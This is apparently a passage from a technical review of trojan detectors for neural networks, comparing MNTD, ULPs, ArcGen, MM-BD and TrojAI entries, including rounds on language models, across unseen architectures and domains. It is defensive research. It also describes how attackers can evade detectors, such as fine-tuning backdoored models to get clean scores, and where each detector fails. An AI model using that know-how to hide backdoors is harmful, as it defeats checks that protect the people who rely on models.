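| Question answering, September 2021 | Trigger in the passage, not in the question alone | 74% | 87% |
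| Question answering, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | Phrase trigger for named-entity recognition | 32% | 86% |

In the rows about triggers, "other models" includes the clean ones, so part of the difference may come from clean models being easier to judge.

Trojans were harder to detect in models with few classes in both rounds listed, but not for every team's detectors. In Round 4, the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors had more trouble with few classes and the TrinitySRITrojAI detectors with many. Reese and colleagues attribute this difference to the teams' methods. The share of poisoned data also shifted Round 4 accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the report is inconsistent about the direction. In its analysis, heavier poisoning made detection harder, while its summary lists lighter poisoning as the difficulty.

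The source dataset consistently had little effect on detection accuracy. In Round 4, the choice of background photographs shifted accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and the text rounds of 2021 and January 2022 showed similarly small effects. These results would be evidence of generalization to unseen datasets only if the training models had used different sources from the test models. Where both sets used the same sources, the detectors had already trained on models from each source.

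Results were less encouraging in Round 13, where the training and test models came from different distributions. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors were unaffected by the source of the background images, but the weaker detectors from ICSI and TrinitySRITrojAI were sensitive to it, including to whether the images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

Adversarial training might explain why detectors from Round 2 did poorly on Round 3, but the evidence conflicts. A separate analysis in the program used Tetrad, a tool that searches data for possible causal links. It found a possible link between adversarial training and the best detector's scores in both Round 4 and a text round from April 2021, but the decision trees for that text round showed that adversarial training had almost no effect.

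The published margins of error are also too narrow. For example, the 94% accuracy on object-detection models trained for fewer than four epochs has a margin of 0.7 percentage points. That margin is calculated as if the 4,620 verdicts were independent, but they come from 70 detectors judging the same set of about 66 models. If the detectors all failed on the same models, the margin would be nearly 6 points. A defender can use these findings to decide which properties to vary in a population, but not to predict a detector's accuracy precisely.

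### Moving to another domain

The test team couldn't run an image detector on text classifiers or game-playing agents, because each detector was specific to a task and a type of input. The program's conclusion about transfer between domains is therefore based on the teams' experience, not on a measured drop in performance. Reese and colleagues report that the general technique often stayed the same but adapting it to a new domain took significant work.

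The ICSI team's general approach, using weight statistics, did well in several domains, but the team had labeled training models for each round. The results therefore suggest that the method can be reused, but they don't show that a detector trained in one domain would work in another. A defender facing a new domain would need a new population of labeled models to find out whether the method works there.

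Results can differ greatly even between domains that sound alike. In the round on PDF malware, 120 submissions from ten teams met the standard for the analysis of hard models. In the round on Android apps, 20 submissions from five teams met it, with an average AUC of 0.95. No detector met it in the August 2024 round on Windows malware, and the five that passed a relaxed standard had an average AUC of 0.72. Network design may partly explain the difference, since the Android classifiers used fully connected layers while the Windows classifiers used embeddings and convolutions.

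Good detection results on language models can quickly become outdated. The April 2024 round produced perfect AUCs, but the detectors submitted to the October 2024 round, which used instruction-tuned models, scored below 0.6.

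## Results on unseen architectures

A vendor who offers a model only through an interface may not reveal its architecture, so the defender may have no reference models of the same design. In the original study, MNTD scored above 0.8 on every architecture held out of its reference population, but in a 2025 rerun it was close to guessing on several.

### MNTD on dogs and cats

Xu and colleagues used models that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats. They held out one of six architectures at a time and trained MNTD on 32 clean and 32 trojaned models of each of the other five. These add up to 320 reference models, not the 640 reported in the paper. The defender had 10% of the 20,000 training images and the attacker had 50%. The attacker drew trojans from the jumbo distribution, so MNTD had seen these kinds of trojan in training but not the held-out architecture.

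| Held-out architecture | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94% |

The average is 85%, so MNTD clearly did better than chance. The differences between architectures could easily be noise, since each figure comes from only 16 clean and 16 trojaned models.

Similar architectures in the population probably don't explain the good scores. Four of the six held-out architectures had a close relative there (when ResNet-18 was held out, for example, MNTD still trained on ResNet-50), and they averaged 84%. MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet had none and averaged 87%. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Xu and colleagues don't report MNTD's score on this task for architectures that were in the population, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost on unseen ones.

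Kolouri and colleagues had run a similar test on ULPs. They trained the detector on traffic-sign models of one fixed design, then tested it on 600 VGG-like and 400 ResNet-like networks with randomly varied depth and width. ULPs trained on either type also worked on the other, with some loss of sensitivity. They therefore recommend training on the same type of architecture as the models to be checked.

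### A rerun with larger losses

Yang and colleagues trained MNTD, ULPs and ArcGen on a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18, with 256 clean and 256 trojaned models of each. They tested the detectors on these architectures and on three others. These are the AUCs for patch triggers in traffic-sign models:

| Architecture | In the population? | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
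| Simple CNN | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

MNTD was barely better than guessing on all three unseen architectures. ULPs scored 0.32 on EfficientNetB0, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance. The detector usually ranked trojaned models below clean ones. Reversing its scores would fix this, but the defender would need labeled EfficientNetB0 models to know to do so.

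The next table averages the three seen and the three unseen architectures for each task.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | ULPs, seen | ULPs, unseen | ArcGen, seen | ArcGen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Patch | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Traffic signs | Blended | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MNIST digits | Patch | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
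| MNIST digits | Blended | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

On unseen architectures, MNTD's score fell by 0.13 to 0.37 and ArcGen's by 0.06 to 0.19. MNTD's score fell least on patches in photographs, where it had little room to fall because it was only 0.69 on the architectures MNTD had trained on. The small drop therefore isn't evidence of robustness.

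The abstract of the ArcGen paper reports an improvement of up to 42.5% over MNTD. That maximum comes from MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models with blended triggers, where ArcGen's AUC was 0.97 and MNTD's was 0.55. Over all 18 comparisons on unseen architectures, ArcGen's AUC was higher by an average of 0.23, which is still large.

ArcGen scored lower on EfficientNetB0 than on the other two unseen architectures in four of the six tests, although Yang and colleagues call its low score on EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign models an isolated case. One of the four tests used patches in photographs, and there ArcGen scored 0.75 on EfficientNetB0 and at least 0.92 on the seen architectures.

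#### Vision transformers

For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used a population of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 models, with 64 clean and 64 trojaned models of each. The unseen architectures were SENet18, ShuffleNetV2 and three vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and process them much as a language model processes words. The transformers started from pretrained weights.

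For patch triggers, ArcGen scored 0.88 on SENet18, 0.94 on ShuffleNetV2 and between 0.80 and 0.88 on the transformers. MNTD scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on all eight architectures, so its scores didn't drop sharply as they had on traffic signs. For blended triggers, MNTD did much better on the transformers (0.85 to 0.92) than on ResNet18 (0.58), even though ResNet18 was in its population, so a defender can't predict a detector's accuracy just from whether an architecture was in the population.

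### Hard architectures and unfamiliar ones

Some architectures may be harder to judge regardless of whether the detector has trained on them. Yang and colleagues' results can help check this because they also tested MM-BD, a detector that needs no reference models. For each class, MM-BD searches for the widest margin by which the model can score that class above all others, and it flags the model if one class has an unusually wide margin. Since MM-BD doesn't train on any architecture, differences in its scores across architectures must have some other cause.

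On patches in traffic-sign models, MM-BD had AUCs of 0.95 on SENet18 and 0.96 on ResNet18, but 0.79 on MobileNetV2, 0.74 on ShuffleNetV2 and 0.49 on EfficientNetB0. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. The last three architectures, which were held out of the main experiment, were therefore harder for MM-BD too, and this may explain some of the drop in performance of MNTD and ULPs. On the ImageNet transformers, MM-BD's AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.53.

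The hardest architectures differ between detectors, though. Yu and colleagues adjusted DFBScanner, their last-layer detector, to each architecture and dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only 66% of trojaned models with a small six-layer convolutional design, compared with 96% for EfficientNet-B3. They suggest that the small network spreads the trojan's traces over several fully connected layers, while DFBScanner reads only the last one.

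Testing a detector on the same architecture with and without that architecture in the population separates the two effects. Yang and colleagues trained the three learned detectors on eight combinations of architectures, using patch triggers in traffic-sign models. Four architectures appear in some combinations but not in others. The table shows the average AUC for each case.

| Architecture under test | MNTD, in population | MNTD, left out | ULPs, in population | ULPs, left out | ArcGen, in population | ArcGen, left out |
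|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SENet18 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Leaving an architecture out of training lowered every average, so unfamiliarity does hurt detection. MNTD dropped by an average of 0.27 in this experiment and 0.37 in the main traffic-sign experiment, while ArcGen dropped by 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. The leave-one-out comparison is fairer because the architecture under test stays the same, although the rest of the population still varies.

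### Choosing the training architectures

None of the eight populations included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0, so we can compare all eight on these two architectures. Averaging over all six architectures would favor the larger populations, because their detectors were trained on more of the six.

| Training architectures | MNTD, ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD, EfficientNetB0 | ULPs, ShuffleNetV2 | ULPs, EfficientNetB0 | ArcGen, ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen, EfficientNetB0 |
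|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
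| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

MNTD and ArcGen both did better on average with three architectures in the reference population than with two. ArcGen's mean over the two test architectures rose from 0.77 with pairs to 0.83 with trios, and MNTD's rose from 0.59 to 0.65. But Yang and colleagues point out that both methods did better with the pair of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 than with the trio of simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18. For ArcGen, that pair also beat two other trios and the population with all four architectures.

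The choice of architectures seems to matter more than their number. In both comparisons available in the table, adding MobileNetV2 to the population raised the scores of all three detectors on both test architectures. This is probably because MobileNetV2 resembles the test architectures. All three architectures use a lightweight form of convolution that filters each channel separately, and EfficientNetB0 is built mainly from MobileNetV2's type of block.

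Adding the simple CNN to the reference population usually made detection worse. Adding it to MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 worsened all three detectors on both test architectures, and ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 dropped from 0.90 to 0.73. The addition increased the population by 512 models, so a shortage of examples can't be the cause. Perhaps trojans in the simple CNN are so easy to recognize that the meta-classifier learns clues specific to that network. Yang and colleagues leave the question to future work.

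A defender who expects to check compact networks should therefore start by including compact networks in the reference population. Refitting the detector with each training architecture left out in turn is also useful, because it can show whether one of them is making the detector worse.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues randomly chose the three architectures for the population in the main traffic-sign experiment. Of the four trios, this one was the worst for every detector on both ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. With the best trio and the same number of models, MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 rose from 0.52 to 0.82, which is within the range Xu and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues' populations had five architectures, and five of the six populations included MobileNetV2.

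Two other differences should have helped the detectors in the traffic-sign rerun, so they don't explain its weaker results. Xu and colleagues used 64 reference models per architecture, compared with 512 in the rerun, and their defender had 10% of the training data, compared with 45%.

The number of classes might explain part of the disagreement. With ten queries, a dog-and-cat model gives 20 probabilities, but only ten are independent because each pair adds up to 1. A traffic-sign model with 43 classes gives 430 probabilities, so architectures have many more ways to differ. All three detectors lost the most on traffic signs, which fits this explanation, but only one dataset in the rerun had 43 classes, so the cause could be something else about traffic signs.

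MNTD also did worse in the rerun on simple CIFAR-10 classifiers, even though this design was in the population both times. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.68 on patches and from 0.95 to 0.76 on blended triggers. The smaller population is unlikely to be the whole reason, since MNTD had done well with even fewer models in the original study. In their comparison of training requirements, Yang and colleagues list 50 epochs for MNTD, 300 for ArcGen and 500 for ULPs. They don't report whether longer training would have improved MNTD.

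The studies roughly agree on ImageNet, where MNTD's AUCs were 0.73 to 0.88 for patch triggers in the rerun and 0.81 to 0.90 in the original test. Overall, the evidence suggests that MNTD can work on an unseen architecture when the population is well chosen, but that its score on one unseen architecture poorly predicts its score on another.

### How architecture changes the features

Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in output. Networks with different architectures can learn the same task equally well and still give different probabilities for the same unusual query, so the meta-classifier receives features unlike any it has trained on.

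The main evidence is a set of plots of MNTD's and ULPs' features, in which each architecture has its own region. The features therefore carry a lot of information about architecture. However, the plots come from t-SNE, which keeps close neighbors together but doesn't preserve distances between clusters, so they can't show how far apart the architectures are. The seen architectures also occupy separate regions, yet MNTD works well on them in traffic-sign models, so separation doesn't prevent detection when the meta-classifier has labeled examples from each region.

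A simple model shows what else has to change. Suppose the features of a model $m$ with architecture $r$ are

$$F(m) = a_r + b\,d_r + \varepsilon,$$

where $a_r$ is the typical position of clean models with that architecture, $b$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, $d_r$ is the average change that a trojan causes, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between individual models. A linear meta-classifier with weights $w$ then gives the score

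$$w\cdot F(m) = w\cdot a_r + b\,(w\cdot d_r) + w\cdot\varepsilon.$$

A new position $a_r$ shifts all the scores equally, which can make the threshold unusable but can't change the AUC on that architecture. The AUC falls only if the trojan's effect $d_r$ aligns less with $w$ or the variation between models grows. If $w\cdot d_r$ becomes negative, the detector ranks trojaned models below clean ones.

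ULPs, as published by Kolouri and colleagues, has a linear meta-classifier of this kind. Its AUC of 0.32 on EfficientNetB0 therefore suggests that trojans push this network's outputs in a different direction. Separate regions in a plot don't reveal this difference. MNTD's meta-classifier is a small neural network, so a new position can also change its response to the trojan's effect.

Differences in test accuracy between architectures predict MNTD's drops in AUC poorly, though Yang and colleagues offer these differences as further evidence. Clean ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models were almost equally accurate, at 97.0% and 96.8%, but MNTD's AUC was 0.89 on ResNet18 and 0.57 on MobileNetV2.

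Work on language models independently supports this explanation. *PerD* (2022) summarizes each language model as a histogram and feeds it to a meta-classifier. On sentiment classification, the histograms seemed to follow different distributions for RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, so the researchers trained a separate meta-classifier for each. ArcGen's smaller losses also fit the explanation, since its training pushes the features of different architectures together.

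### Weight-based detectors and models of a different shape

A query-based detector can at least accept a model with an unfamiliar architecture if the number of classes is the same, but many weight-based detectors can't. If a detector uses individual weights as features, each coefficient in its meta-classifier corresponds to a particular position in a particular tensor. A network with different layers may have no weight at that position, or one that has a different function.

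Summary statistics computed for each layer still give a feature vector whose length depends on the network's depth. Five statistics per layer give 90 features for an 18-layer network and 250 for a 50-layer one. The defender could average each statistic over all layers to get a vector of fixed length, but that would make a trojan that leaves its trace in only one layer harder to detect.

Reese and colleagues describe a more flexible design from the SRI team in the TrojAI program. For each layer, the detector computes 100-bin histograms of the weights and of the eigenvalues. It treats the layers as an unordered collection, so their number and order no longer matter. The team acknowledges that ignoring the order may be too strong an assumption. It ignores the order because of its intuition that a trojan in one part of a network often affects the behavior of the whole, which should help the detector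 on unseen architectures.

DFBScanner avoids the problem by using only the last layer, where it computes the same measurements for each class regardless of the rest of the network. With one set of measurements for all architectures and datasets, it caught 96.3% of trojaned models and flagged 2.9% of clean ones, almost as good as the version described earlier, which has a separate set for each combination. But Yu and colleagues configured both versions with models of every architecture in the test, so neither result measures performance on an unseen architecture. They also found that the fixed thresholds of three other detectors, including MM-BD, were no longer optimal when the architecture or dataset changed. They reset those thresholds for each combination, which a defender facing an unseen architecture can't do.

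## Changing the population or the detector to generalize better

### Adding variety to the population

The simplest change is to train more kinds of reference model. Adding an attack family requires working attack code and a share of the trojaned models, while adding an architecture requires both clean and trojaned models. More variety usually helps. Sun and colleagues' adapter detector became much more accurate on unseen attacks when they trained it on three attacks instead of one. But adding a simple convolutional network to a traffic-sign population made detection worse on other architectures.

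The training recipe is easier to vary. Reese and colleagues conclude that many TrojAI detectors handled changes in architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of epochs and model accuracy. The detectors had mostly been trained on the architectures they were tested on, so this doesn't contradict the drop in performance on unseen architectures. A defender can draw the learning rate and number of epochs at random for each reference model with little extra compute, but clean and trojaned models need to get the same mix.

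### Matching attacks across architectures

In a jumbo population, every trojaned model has its own random attack setting. If a detector does better on ResNets than on MobileNets, the ResNets may just have had easier attacks. Yang and colleagues instead use each attack setting on every architecture in the population. For example, a simple CNN, a SENet18 and a ResNet18 might all be trained to give the same target label for inputs containing the same patch. Any difference in their outputs then comes from the architecture or from chance in training.

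Matching reduces the variety of attacks. With 256 trojaned models on each of three architectures, an unmatched population could contain 768 attack settings, but a matched one contains 256. Failed trojans also leave some groups incomplete. If 90% of models pass the attack-success check and failures are independent, only 73% of the groups of three will be complete. The defender can train replacements or keep the incomplete groups, since ArcGen can use any group with at least two models.

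### How ArcGen aligns features

ArcGen starts from the same kind of features as MNTD, the probabilities $F(m)$ that a model gives on a set of learned queries. It passes them through two fully connected layers, called alignment layers, before the meta-classifier sees them. For reference model $m_i$, the aligned features are

$$e_i = \text{align}(F(m_i)).$$

The aligned list is as long as the original, which is 430 numbers for a 43-class model and ten queries. The alignment layers have about 1.5 million parameters but are trained on only 1,536 models. To limit memorization, ArcGen uses dropout, which switches off a random half of the layers' outputs at each training step.

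Three losses train the queries and the alignment layers. The detection loss, $L_{\text{detect}}$, is the usual average penalty for wrong scores over the $N$ reference models, but computed from the aligned features.

The next loss uses a discriminator, a small network that learns to name a model's architecture from its aligned features. Let $r_i$ be the architecture of model $i$, and $q_r(e)$ the probability that the discriminator gives to architecture $r$. Its loss is

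$$L_{\text{arch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_{r_i}(e_i).$$

The discriminator's parameters are adjusted to lower $L_{\text{arch}}$, while the queries and alignment layers are adjusted to lower

$$L_{\text{detect}} - \lambda L_{\text{arch}},$$

which rewards them for making the discriminator fail. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. If the features contain no information about which of three equally common architectures a model has, the discriminator can do no better than give each a probability of one third, for a loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

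This loss works best if every architecture has the same share of trojaned models. If 80% of the ResNets but only 20% of the simple CNNs were trojaned, signs of a trojan would help the discriminator predict the architecture, so training would push the alignment layers to remove those signs. ArcGen's population avoids this because half the models of each architecture are trojaned.

The last loss pulls matched trojaned models together. For each group $S$ of $n_S$ trojaned models with the same attack setting, it averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

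$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{n_S(n_S-1)} \sum_{\substack{k,l\in S\\ k\neq l}} \left(1 - \frac{e_k\cdot e_l}{\|e_k\|\,\|e_l\|}\right).$$

Cosine distance compares the proportions of two lists and ignores their overall size. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have distance 0, while $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ have distance 0.04. ArcGen applies this loss in a separate step every five epochs. On its own, the loss would be lowest if every model had the same features, but the detection loss discourages that.

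Yang and colleagues also set a random portion of the reference models' weights to zero during training. They call this architecture randomization because removing connections imitates a change in a network's design. Removing connections can't imitate a different type of layer, though, and zeroing too many weights could disable the trojan in a model still labeled "trojaned".

### What each part of ArcGen contributes

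Yang and colleagues removed one part of ArcGen at a time and retested it on the traffic-sign models from their main experiment. The table gives the average of the patch AUCs over the three seen and the three unseen architectures, and the AUC with all the models pooled.

| Version | Patch, seen | Patch, unseen | Patch, pooled | Blended, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
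| No matching loss | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.860 | 0.887 |
| No discriminator loss | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.838 | 0.856 |
| Neither of these losses | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| No random masking | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| No alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.538 | 0.569 |

Without the two alignment losses, ArcGen does about as well as MNTD, whose pooled AUC for patches was 0.746. The extra layers and the random masking therefore add little by themselves. Either loss alone recovers most of the gain, so the two seem to have largely overlapping effects.

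A defender who already has an unmatched population could probably use the discriminator alone and lose only about 0.01. The experiment dropped the matching loss but kept the matched models, so it doesn't test this directly. An unmatched population would also contain more attack settings, which might offset that decrease.

In the version without alignment layers, which had an AUC of 0.538, Yang and colleagues moved the layers into the meta-classifier. The discriminator therefore received the raw probabilities, and only the queries could be adjusted to hide the architecture. Training broke down, and the detector was close to guessing even on architectures in its population. MNTD also has no alignment layers and does much better, so the layers are necessary for this kind of adversarial training but not for detection in general.

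No version did well on EfficientNetB0. Full ArcGen scored 0.62 on patches, compared with 0.49 without the two losses and 0.63 with only the matching loss removed. The discriminator can remove differences only between architectures in the population, so a network with another design may still produce unfamiliar features. The best set of training architectures raised the score to 0.90, a larger gain than the two losses provided.

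ArcGen also depends on trojans having similar effects in different architectures. To test this, Yang and colleagues acted as an attacker and trained trojaned models of three architectures together, with an added loss that makes their features cluster by architecture. The attack success rate stayed near 0, which they take as evidence that most trojan features don't depend on architecture. But the test used only five groups of three models, and the added loss may have overwhelmed the training on triggers. An attacker who fine-tuned trojaned models to get clean scores from ArcGen did better, lowering its pooled AUC to 0.69.

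### Features that ignore the order of neurons

Sorting each tensor's weights, as Huster and colleagues did, removes the arbitrary order of a network's units but discards information about which weights belong to the same unit. The SRI team in the TrojAI program looked for features that ignore the order of the units but keep more of this information.

Reese and colleagues explain the idea with a function of three inputs. If it includes terms up to the second order, it has 13 coefficients: a constant, three for the single inputs and nine for products of two inputs. Suppose the result must be the same whatever the order of the inputs. The three single-input coefficients then have to be equal, and so do those for the squares and those for the products of different inputs. The function reduces to

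$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2,$$

with only four coefficients. The inputs $(2, -1, 3)$ have a sum of 4 and a sum of squares of 14, and so does any reordering of them. With $N$ inputs, the function still needs four coefficients instead of $N^2+N+1$, which helps when a defender has few reference models.

For a weight matrix, the features should stay the same when rows or columns change places. Consider

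$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ both contain two ones and two zeros, so sorting their entries makes them identical. But no reordering of rows and columns turns one into the other. The sum of the squared row totals distinguishes them, because it is $2^2+0^2=4$ for $W_1$ and $1^2+1^2=2$ for $W_2$.

The SRI team's network learns features of this kind from labeled models. It alternates small fully connected layers with steps that multiply entries and sum over rows or columns, and it averages the results at the end. The team tried three kinds of input: histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, the raw weights, and histograms of weight gradients. The gradients measure how the model's loss responds to small changes in its weights, given inputs with possible triggers, so this version has to run the model. Reese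 and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Round | Histograms | Raw weights | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | – | 0.90 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | – | 0.51 |
| Agents crossing lava, July 2023 | 0.98 | – | – |

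On PDF malware, learning from raw weights worked better than using histograms. But analyzing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights took more memory than a 24 GB GPU has. Other teams' detectors did even better on that round, with AUCs of up to 0.99.

Ignoring the order of the weights can discard useful information. On the fine-tuned image classifiers of September 2022, the order-invariant histograms scored 0.68, while Huster and colleagues' linear method, which uses each weight's position, scored 0.99. The histograms did best on the lava-crossing agents, which started from random weights, so order-invariant features, like sorting, seem better suited to models trained from scratch.

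These results don't measure how well the features transfer to an unseen architecture. The hardest test of transfer was the object-detection round of February 2023, where the training and test models came from different distributions. The gradient version did no better than chance in that round. The team reached an AUC of 0.76 by giving the same kind of network a table of which classes the model confused on triggered inputs.

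### Retraining the detector on a new population

A defender can also keep the detection method and retrain it whenever the models to be checked change. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI required official submissions to include software that could both evaluate a single model and retrain itself on a new population of similar models. Teams could skip the software requirements and still get scores on the same test models, but those scores weren't official.

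Retraining a detector avoids designing a new one, but the defender still has to train or obtain a new labeled population. The detector's own training settings may also need adjusting. Reese and colleagues varied these settings one at a time in a boosted-decision-tree detector from the ICSI team. They retrained it with 128 values of each setting and ran it on 119 models. They describe these as object-detection models, although the attacks and scores match the PDF malware round.

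When Reese and colleagues varied the learning rate, 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong, and many of the same learning rates produced both right and wrong verdicts. When they varied the minimum number of examples in each branch's final group, only 1% were wrong, mostly in a range that a defender could avoid. A defender who retrains a detector should therefore choose its settings again on validation models. Reese and colleagues leave retraining on other rounds' models to future work, so the requirement made detectors reusable in principle but did not establish how well they work on a new population.

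### Detectors that need no population

*MM-BD* (2022) needs no reference models, because it only checks whether one class has an unusually wide output margin. If $z_c(x)$ is a model's raw score for class $c$ on input $x$, the margin for that class is

$$M_c = \max_x \Big[z_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} z_k(x)\Big].$$

The defender also needs no clean images and assumes nothing about the type of trigger. However, *MM-BD* reports that this signature appears only when the attack success rate is high enough, so a weak trojan may go undetected.

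Yang and colleagues compared ArcGen with MM-BD on patch trojans. The table shows the average AUCs of both methods, and of MNTD, over MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The learned detectors' populations did not include these three architectures.

| Task | MNTD | MM-BD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MNIST digits | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

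On these architectures, MM-BD, which needs no reference models, did better on average than a meta-classifier trained on 1,536 of them. ArcGen had a higher average than both, although MM-BD beat it on SENet18 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The comparison favors ArcGen in one respect, because its reference population included patch trojans. A test on warping or color-depth attacks would show whether ArcGen still does better when both the architecture and the attack are new.

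A small population of labeled models can improve a fixed rule. Another TrojAI team, at UC San Diego, adds up the last layer's weights for each class and tests statistically whether one total is an outlier. How much these totals normally vary depends on the architecture and dataset, so Reese and colleagues suggest using labeled models to set the threshold. Setting one threshold takes far fewer models than training a meta-classifier.

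#### Trigger inversion on larger models

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion did especially well as models grew larger, while weight analysis worked best on smaller models with a reference set available. But the program also reduced its training sets over time, and smaller training sets hurt a meta-classifier more than trigger inversion, which needs no labeled models. The results therefore don't show how well a meta-classifier would do with thousands of large reference models, though few defenders could afford to train that many.

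The two object-detection rounds suggest that variety matters as well as size. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from Purdue University, had an AUC of 0.95 in the August 2022 round and came second to a customized version of the same method. In the more varied February 2023 round, it scored 0.93 and beat the runner-up by 21%. Its developers note that the earlier round used only two architectures and one dataset, which favored meta-classifiers.

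For language models, the same group's BAIT searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to its continuation. BAIT had a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round, and again on a revised version of that round without any tuning.

BAIT relies on the trojan having a fixed response, so it is poorly suited to trojans like those of the October 2024 round, where the models wrote a new advertisement for each question. Other fixed rules have similar weaknesses. Neural Cleanse performed close to chance on all-to-all trojans that MNTD detected easily. MM-BD searches for an unusual class, which can't work on a model with only two classes because neither margin can be an outlier relative to the other. With a reference population, the defender can add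 a newly discovered attack to the population and refit the detector without working out a new rule.

Trained meta-classifiers are also usually much faster than trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues report that existing inversion methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN reduced the scan time to a few hundred seconds by limiting the search to plausible classes, image regions and trigger shapes.

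#### Screening with one detector and confirming with another

Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to confirm the alarms. Suppose each detector catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 models, 100 of them trojaned, both detectors would flag 81 trojaned models and about 25 clean ones. About 77% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned, compared with 15% of those flagged by one detector alone, but requiring both would miss nine more trojaned models.

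In practice, the two detectors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a clean model with a natural trojan could fool both. Also, if the meta-classifier used for screening gives low scores to trojaned models of an unseen architecture, the defender will never run trigger inversion on them. A defender can reduce this risk by running trigger inversion on every model with an unfamiliar architecture and on a random sample of the models that passed the screen.
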